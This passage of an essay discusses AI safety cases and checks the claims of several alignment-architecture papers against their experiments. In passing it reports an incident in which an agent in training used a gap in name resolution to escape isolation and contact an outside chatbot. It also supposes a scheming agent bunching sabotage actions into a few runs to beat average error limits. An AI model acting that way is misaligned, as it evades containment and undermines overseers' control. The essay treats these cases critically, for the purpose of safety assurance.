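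Debate can also fail if a dishonest debater presents an argument with a flaw that neither side could find in a realistic amount of time. The sketch relies on a protocol designed to make this a losing strategy, but the protocol was unpublished when the sketch was written. Experiments offer only partial support for debate. It has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but by then this hadn't carried over to cases where debaters and judges had much the same information.

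For the last key claim, the company needs a limit on the errors in each run, because an average isn't enough. Suppose each run involves 20,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1%, so the agent takes 20 bad actions per run on average. If sabotage takes 100 bad actions and the errors are independent, the agent will practically never reach that number. But a scheming agent could take 100 bad actions in one run out of five and none in the others, which gives the same average.

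The company also puts each finished paper through several debates and uses it only if it passes them all. This repetition protects against random mistakes, but much less against a blind spot shared across the debates, because the same model argues before the same simulated judges every time.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". They leave some evidence boxes in their diagram blank, including the one for small errors in the probabilities. These blanks make the sketch useful as a research plan because they show what would have to be discovered before a company could rely on the argument. They also suggest combining it with other arguments, such as those based on tests of behaviour or studies of the model's internal workings, so that the case could survive a flaw in one. That helps to the extent that the arguments don't share an assumption.

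### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

In September, after the July incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. The post calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

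In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company guards against harm as a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. Before each move, 日本時事新聞 reports, a review must cover both the model and its safeguards. A safety case would be a natural basis for such a review. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on software that blocks dangerous actions. If the evidence is inadequate, OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold release.

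### Objections and replies

A safety case begins with its conclusion, and the people who write it usually work for the company that wants to release the system, so they may look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

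They partly agree. They think too much work on AI safety cases starts when the model is finished and argues that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not just because the test planes didn't crash. They want developers to begin the case by listing hazards before building the system, and to keep revising the case until the system is retired.

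Independent reviewers can also counter the bias, especially if their job is to find defeaters. Shah and colleagues recommend separating the red team from the people who build the safeguards, to avoid "shared blind spots". They also recommend giving the red team advantages such as full knowledge of the defences, since real attackers may try harder than it does. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

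However, outsiders can't verify a claim that nobody has stated precisely. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that evidence could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers will have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies press to continue. Westover expects dangerous development to go on as before, but with reviewers' approval. As a temporary measure, he would prefer a fixed rule, such as a six-month wait before companies may use a new model for AI research.

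The debate sketch supports much of Westover's objection, since the case could not be completed even on paper. The objection has less force for the purchasing agent's spending limit, where a reviewer can check every step. An incomplete case is still useful if the reviewer has the authority to reject it because of its gaps, but better diagrams won't help if the reviewer lacks that authority.

Another objection is that the numbers in a safety case are often invented, like the 95% for each of the five premises above. Multiplying guesses makes the result look more precise than it is. The company can reply by marking which figures it measured and which it judged, and by showing how much the result depends on the judgements. Suppose four of the premises are each 99% likely, but reviewers' estimates for the fifth, the side-claim that the list covers every serious danger, range from 60% to 95%. The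 lower bound for the whole case then ranges from 56% to 91%. Perfect evidence for the other four would raise that bound by only four points, so the company should spend its money on a better search for dangers.

Incidents show which claims in a safety argument were wrong. On 20 September 2026, 日本時事新聞 reports, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. Monitoring worked as claimed, but the agent was not isolated as claimed, and the response was slow. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. It now has a central control that stops a research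 model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

If the purchasing company has an incident of its own, it should check whether its safety case had listed the cause as a defeater. If so, the response to that defeater was inadequate and needs replacing. If not, the design review missed a danger, and the company should be less confident that it missed no others.

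## Where architecture papers claim more than they show

A safety case pairs each claim with its evidence. Papers that introduce alignment architectures rarely do this, but readers can compare the abstract with the experiments themselves. The evaluation of *HADA* falls well short of the claims in its abstract, and three other papers have similar gaps.

*Admissibility Alignment* presents a simulation-based architecture called MAP-AI (Monte Carlo Alignment for Policy). MAP-AI rejects any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that breaks a constraint too often or risks losses that are too severe, then picks the best of the rest. Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that alignment researchers should use more control theory, the mathematics of steering a changing system towards a target. The paper proposes an Alignment Control Stack with ten layers, from hardware to society. In *Dialogical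 Reasoning Across AI Architectures*, Cox (2026) has language models argue about a proposed approach to alignment and treats their objections as a test of it.

| Paper | Strongest claim in the abstract | What the author tested | What the evidence supports | Limits the author concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Admissibility Alignment* | MAP-AI is "a practical foundation for governing AI systems" | Two fixed policies in a simple simulation, with no AI model | Feasibility of the calculation | Results depend on the simulated scenarios and guarantee nothing |
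| Perrier | Control theory and the stack will create a more comprehensive framework for alignment | Nothing, though the paper works through a mathematical example | No claim about a real AI system | It is a position paper, the example is a toy model and the approach is incomplete |
| Cox | Dialogue among models gives "more comprehensive evaluation than single-model assessment" | Six dialogues among three models about one proposal | Feasibility of holding such dialogues | One proposal, short dialogues and no check by human experts |

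### Meeting one's own requirements

When designers choose both the objectives and the test cases, a design can pass without being effective, as *HADA* did. MAP-AI's main test is a simpler example because anyone can check it by hand.

MAP-AI accepts a policy only if

p ≤ ε and CVaR ≤ κ

Here p is the share of simulated runs that break a constraint. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst runs, in this case the worst 5%. The institution using MAP-AI chooses the limits ε and κ.

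The test in *Admissibility Alignment* compares an aggressive policy with a cautious one over 20 steps. Conditions start out normal, and at each step there is a 2% chance that they turn bad and stay bad. The aggressive policy earns 1.2 points for each normal step and the cautious one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 points for each bad step, and the aggressive policy also loses 10 points once, when conditions change. A run breaks the constraint if its total is −40 or lower. These are the results from 200,000 runs of each policy:

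| | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 8.753 | 8.874 |
| Runs that break the constraint | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of runs | 47.4 | 37.6 |

The simulation wasn't needed to find the second row. If conditions turn bad after k normal steps, the totals are

- aggressive: 1.2k − 2(20 − k) − 10 = 3.2k − 50
- cautious: 1.0k − 2(20 − k) = 3k − 40

The cautious policy reaches −40 only if k = 0, which has a 2% probability. The aggressive policy falls to −40 or lower if k is 3 or less, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. Without the 10-point penalty, its total would be 3.2k − 40, and it would break the constraint exactly as often as the cautious policy. The whole difference therefore comes from a penalty that the author gave only to the aggressive policy.

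The test also doesn't show MAP-AI changing a decision. The cautious policy has the higher average total, so simple averaging would have chosen it too. The paper later describes a case where MAP-AI and simple averaging choose differently, but gives no figures for it. It also gives none for its findings about human intervention and about systems under threat of shutdown.

The estimate for the cautious policy has a narrow 95% interval, from 1.97% to 2.09%, but the interval covers only the randomness of the simulation. If the real probability of conditions turning bad were 6% at each step, the cautious policy would break the constraint in 6% of runs, and running more simulations at 2% would not reveal this.

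The paper handles this problem well in its section on scope, which tells users to state their assumptions, check the simulator against known failures and report how much the results change when the assumptions do. It also separates finding failures from estimating how common they are, since a deliberate search for disasters will overrepresent them. But the abstract doesn't mention these conditions or say that the test included no AI model. A more useful test would apply MAP-AI to two versions of the purchasing agent and compare the predicted rates of unwanted orders with the actual rates in use.

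Designers can make the same mistake when they set a threshold. Suppose they give every order a suitability score, then choose a threshold that separates two orders they consider good from two they consider bad. If they report that the threshold classifies all four correctly, they have only described how they chose it. Even if the scores were random, both good orders would score higher than both bad ones one time in six.

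### Guarantees that hold by definition

Suppose the purchasing agent checks each order against a stored list of the company's purposes and blocks any order that is inconsistent with it. By definition, the agent will never place an order that fails this check. But if the list includes "spend the whole budget by December", an order for forty unwanted chairs may pass.

The mathematical example in Perrier's paper has a more technical version of this weakness. It describes a model's training and behaviour with two equations:

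wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ

yₜ = cᵀwₜ + vₜ

Here w is the list of the model's weights, u is the adjustment made at each training step, and y is a score for safety or performance. The terms ξ and v are random noise, and c is a known list of numbers that converts the weights into the score. Perrier adds a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements, and a controller that uses the filter's estimates to adjust the weights. Perrier concludes that together they provably minimize the expected cost.

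That conclusion follows from a well-known theorem because the example assumes a linear system with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. Nobody has shown that a language model's safety score is a known weighted sum of its weights, and these models are highly nonlinear.

Even within the assumed system, the paper's formula for the filter can't work for two or more weights that each have independent noise, because it requires the uncertainty about the weights to settle at a fixed level. Suppose the score is the sum of two weights. Weights of 1 and 1 give a score of 2, and so do weights of 5 and −3. If each weight receives its own random noise, the difference between them drifts, and this drift can't be measured from the score. The resulting uncertainty is ten times as large after 100 steps as after one, and it keeps growing. The controller also steers the weights towards zero, so it is optimal for the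 stated cost only if the target score is zero.

Perrier calls the example a toy model, so these problems don't undermine a claim about any real system, but they show why readers should check a guarantee's assumptions before relying on it. David and colleagues' theorem about alignment contracts also holds almost by definition, but they state its assumptions clearly.

Critics object that modern AI is too complex for control theory, with billions of weights and behaviour that nobody designed. Perrier replies that the field has methods for uncertain systems and that even approximate models can give useful safety bounds. This is a reasonable argument for doing the research, but an approximate model gives a bound only if there is a known limit on its error, and the paper gives none for a language model. The abstract calls the methods of control theory "empirically validated", but they were validated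 on other technologies, and the claim that they transfer to AI still needs evidence.

The stack is useful for organising design reviews because it makes engineers state where each control acts and what it depends on. For the purchasing agent, the rule checker acts on the sixth layer, behavioural output, while retraining acts on the fifth. Perrier points out that poor training data in the fifth layer can undermine a good filter in the sixth. To show that the stack improves designs, someone would need to give the same faulty design to teams that use the stack and teams that don't, then count the faults each team finds.

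A definition can also exclude other people's evidence. *Admissibility Alignment* calls any evaluation of an acting system "incomplete by definition" if it doesn't simulate a range of outcomes. By that standard, a six-month randomised trial of the purchasing agent and the proof of its spending limit would both be incomplete, although each supports its own claim better than a simulation could. A fairer claim is that simulation can reveal severe losses that don't show up in an average.

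### Approval by language models

Cox's dialogues are about Viral Collaborative Wisdom, a framework that draws on peace studies and treats alignment as a relationship to develop rather than a problem of control. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o took turns defending and criticising it in six pairings of 12 messages each. Claude also acted as the monitor, judging the quality of every exchange, and as the translator, summarising each one in plain language.

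The dialogues produced some sensible objections. Claude asked how anyone could distinguish an AI system that had developed moral commitments from one that had learned to imitate them. GPT-4o questioned whether a fast system with many users could hold a real dialogue with everyone affected. A designer could use objections like these to improve a proposal, whichever model they came from.

The study had no single-model condition, so it cannot support the claim that several models provide a more comprehensive evaluation than one. The evidence that each model contributes something different is also weak. The abstract attributes concerns about scalability to Gemini and bias to GPT-4o, but in the results Gemini raises both, and GPT-4o's concerns are about verification and implementation. Cox also reports that the same three concerns recurred across several critics. Each model was the critic in only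 two dialogues, so the differences could be due to chance.

A direct test would compare three dialogues that use the same critic with three that use different critics. People who didn't know which set they were reading would count the valid objections in each. Cox lists dialogues between copies of the same model as future work.

Cox gives two reasons for thinking that the dialogues were substantial. The first is that messages in the middle phase were 42% longer than those at the start, which Cox interprets as genuine deepening. But the instructions for that phase told the defender to explain mechanisms in more detail and the critic to press harder, so longer messages were to be expected. The second reason is that the critics kept disagreeing to the end. But their instructions told them not to give up honest disagreement for the sake of consensus, and one critic, Gemini, still wrote that it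 was convinced the framework was a significant advance.

The monitor doesn't provide an independent check. Cox had three copies of Claude assess the same excerpt, and all three identified the same main pattern. This shows Claude is consistent, but three copies of one model can miss the same things. Claude also took part in four of the six pairings and helped design the study, analyse the data and write the paper. Cox discloses this help and acknowledges that no human experts have checked the quality judgements.

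In early trials, the models unexpectedly called the framework "Cooperative" 90 times and "Collaborative", its real name, only three times. An explicit instruction about the name reversed the ratio. Cox says this illustrates the framework's claim that people must maintain shared meanings through continuing dialogue. But a fixed instruction solved the problem, which fits the control-based view of alignment at least as well. The paper's introduction correctly says that the study does not validate the framework, but its discussion says that the method "provides evidence for the framework it tests".

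Designers sometimes use a much weaker version of this method, describing their architecture to a few chatbots and reporting that all of them approved. Suppose a chatbot approves 95% of sound designs and 90% of unsound ones. One approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and three independent approvals have a combined ratio of about 1.2. Chatbots given the same flattering description are unlikely to be independent, so the combined ratio is probably lower. The designers could estimate the ratio for one approval by submitting 20 designs with a known fatal flaw and 20 with the flaw repaired.

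### Scale, other models and missing comparisons

*HADA* based its claim to support thousands of agents on the capacity of its software, which rules out only one possible obstacle. Thousands of agents might still overwhelm the ethics manager with tickets or give each other conflicting instructions.

A claim about speed can also cover only the fastest part of a system. According to *Admissibility Alignment*, the time MAP-AI needs to choose between policies grows only polynomially, and so fairly slowly, with the number of policies and constraints. This leaves out the time needed for the simulations that supply the figures for that choice. The test used 200,000 runs of 20 steps for each policy, or 4 million steps. If every step required a one-second call to a language model, one policy would take 46 days. The company could use fewer runs or make many calls at once, but it would then have to measure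 the cost and the loss of precision.

Authors also tend to generalise from one model to many. Cox writes about what different "AI architectures" contribute, but tested one version of a model from each of three companies. The scaffold experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues shows how risky this can be. An author who has tested one version should name it and limit the claim to it.

Architecture papers most often omit a comparison with a system that lacks the new architecture. For MAP-AI, the obvious comparison is with choosing the policy that has the best average, which would have led to the same decision. For the dialogues, it is with asking one model for objections several times, and for the Alignment Control Stack, it is with an ordinary design review. These comparisons would take little effort, and without them nobody can tell whether the new architecture improves anything.

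### Navaie's survey of published papers

These problems are easier to find when someone outside the team checks the work. In July 2026, Navaie reported a pilot study of how often alignment papers include such checks and other good practices. The sample had ten papers: four on learning from human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on the internal workings of models and one on robustness.

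| Practice | Papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst cases or adversarial tests | 4 of 10 | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 of 10 | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 of 10 | 0% to 27.8% |
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 | 59.6% to 98.2% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8% to 40.4% |

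Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations, but none cited a replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field. However, the interval for the rate of independent verification still includes about one paper in four.

Navaie points out that the sample is small, that one person did all the coding, and that the markers are only rough signs of good practice. The marker for verification is also weak because other teams usually try to replicate a result after its publication, so a paper can rarely cite a replication of its own main claim. A better measure would also count later replications. The 40% figure for adversarial tests depends on the mix of papers. All four papers on red-teaming and robustness included such tests and none of the other six did, so a sample with more red-teaming papers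 would have given a higher figure. The full study will cover at least 30 papers, each with two coders.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for safety research. To check that people could apply it, he scored eight well-known papers, including OpenAI's GPT-4 report and Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI. A score of 0 means that a practice is absent, 1 that it is partly present and 2 that the paper meets the standard. Navaie gives averages for each research area, which combine into these averages for all eight papers:

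| Principle | What it requires | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Register plans in advance and release code, data and tests, or explain what is withheld | 0.63 |
| Full reporting | Report failures, funding, conflicts of interest and special access | 0.00 |
| Proportionate claims | Match the strength of each claim to measured support | 1.00 |
| Independent verification | Have another team try to reproduce or break the result | 0.63 |
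| Care of research materials | Keep versions of data and code that others can find and run | 0.38 |
| Organised scepticism | Make red-teaming routine and publish the criticism | 0.50 |
| Accounting for uncertainty | Keep a list of assumptions, unknowns and possible failures | 0.00 |
| Relevance to decisions | State what a result does and does not imply, and when to rely on it | 1.00 |

The last principle in the list of duties is "epistemic hygiene", which includes labelling speculation and appointing devil's advocates, but the scoring guide replaces it with relevance to decisions.

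According to the text, independent verification scored near zero in every research area, but the published averages range from 0 to 1.00. This discrepancy may be partly because a paper can score 1 with only strong checks by the original team and no outside verification. The zero for uncertainty is consistent with the pilot, because a paragraph on limitations doesn't count as a structured list of what could be wrong.

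Navaie chose the eight papers as illustrations, not at random, so the audit can't show how good alignment papers are in general. A second coder scored three of the papers, and the two coders agreed on 83% of the 24 scores, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. This is some evidence that different people can apply the scoring guide consistently.

The code also has the problem of self-chosen requirements. Navaie defines five gaps in current practice, matches the eight principles to them and claims "complete dimensional coverage". This shows only that the principles address the gaps they were written to address. Elsewhere Navaie is more careful, describing the code as an unvalidated proposal and setting out four stages of testing. The last stage is a trial comparing research done under the code with research done under existing rules.

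### The case for publishing early

The defence of early evaluation in design science also applies to these papers, especially when the person who thinks of a design lacks the skills to build it. A philosopher might notice a gap that engineers missed, and a programmer might then fill it.

Strict standards could also favour rich laboratories, which can more easily afford red teams, computing power and staff to prepare data for release. Navaie acknowledges this danger and the possibility that the rules would slow research without making it more reliable. If only one company adopted the code, it would bear costs that its competitors avoided. Navaie therefore suggests that journals set the same requirements for everyone and that funders reserve 5% to 10% of their safety-research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Independent researchers could also receive free computing time and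 shared testing tools.

The code has fewer requirements for early work. For exploratory ideas, researchers need only label their conjectures, list the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Claims meant to guide further research also need an analysis plan, full results and materials for replication. Claims to reduce catastrophic risk need outside verification as well. The full code applies only when a claim will be used to justify a decision about deployment or governance.

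This arrangement is sensible, and Perrier's paper largely fits the exploratory level. MAP-AI could fit it too if its abstract presented it as an idea for further testing. Instead, the abstract describes it as "a practical foundation for governing AI systems", which encourages institutions to rely on it for the decisions that need the strongest evidence.

It is reasonable to publish early work with little evidence, but that doesn't justify claiming more than the evidence shows. A small team may not be able to afford a field trial, but it can easily reword a claim to match its evidence.

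### Rewriting an overbroad claim

An author can narrow a claim in five steps, applied here to the statement that MAP-AI is a practical foundation for governing AI systems.

1. **Decide what kind of claim it is.** "Practical foundation" suggests that institutions using MAP-AI will have fewer failures because of it, which is an attribution claim.
2. **Name what the author tested.** This was a pair of fixed policies in a 20-step simulation, with no AI model.
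3. **Give the result and the comparison.** One policy broke the constraint in 7.8% of runs and the other in 2.0%. Choosing the policy with the better average would have led to the same decision.
4. **State the assumption that matters most.** The difference depends on a 10-point penalty that applies to only one policy.
5. **Move the larger hope into a separate sentence.** It can then guide future work without looking like a result.

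The claim could be rewritten as "In a 20-step simulation without an AI model, MAP-AI can reject a policy that breaks a loss limit in 7.8% of runs and accept one that breaks it in 2.0%. This difference comes from a penalty applied only to the first policy, and comparing average results gives the same choice. Future work should test whether MAP-AI improves decisions about real AI systems."
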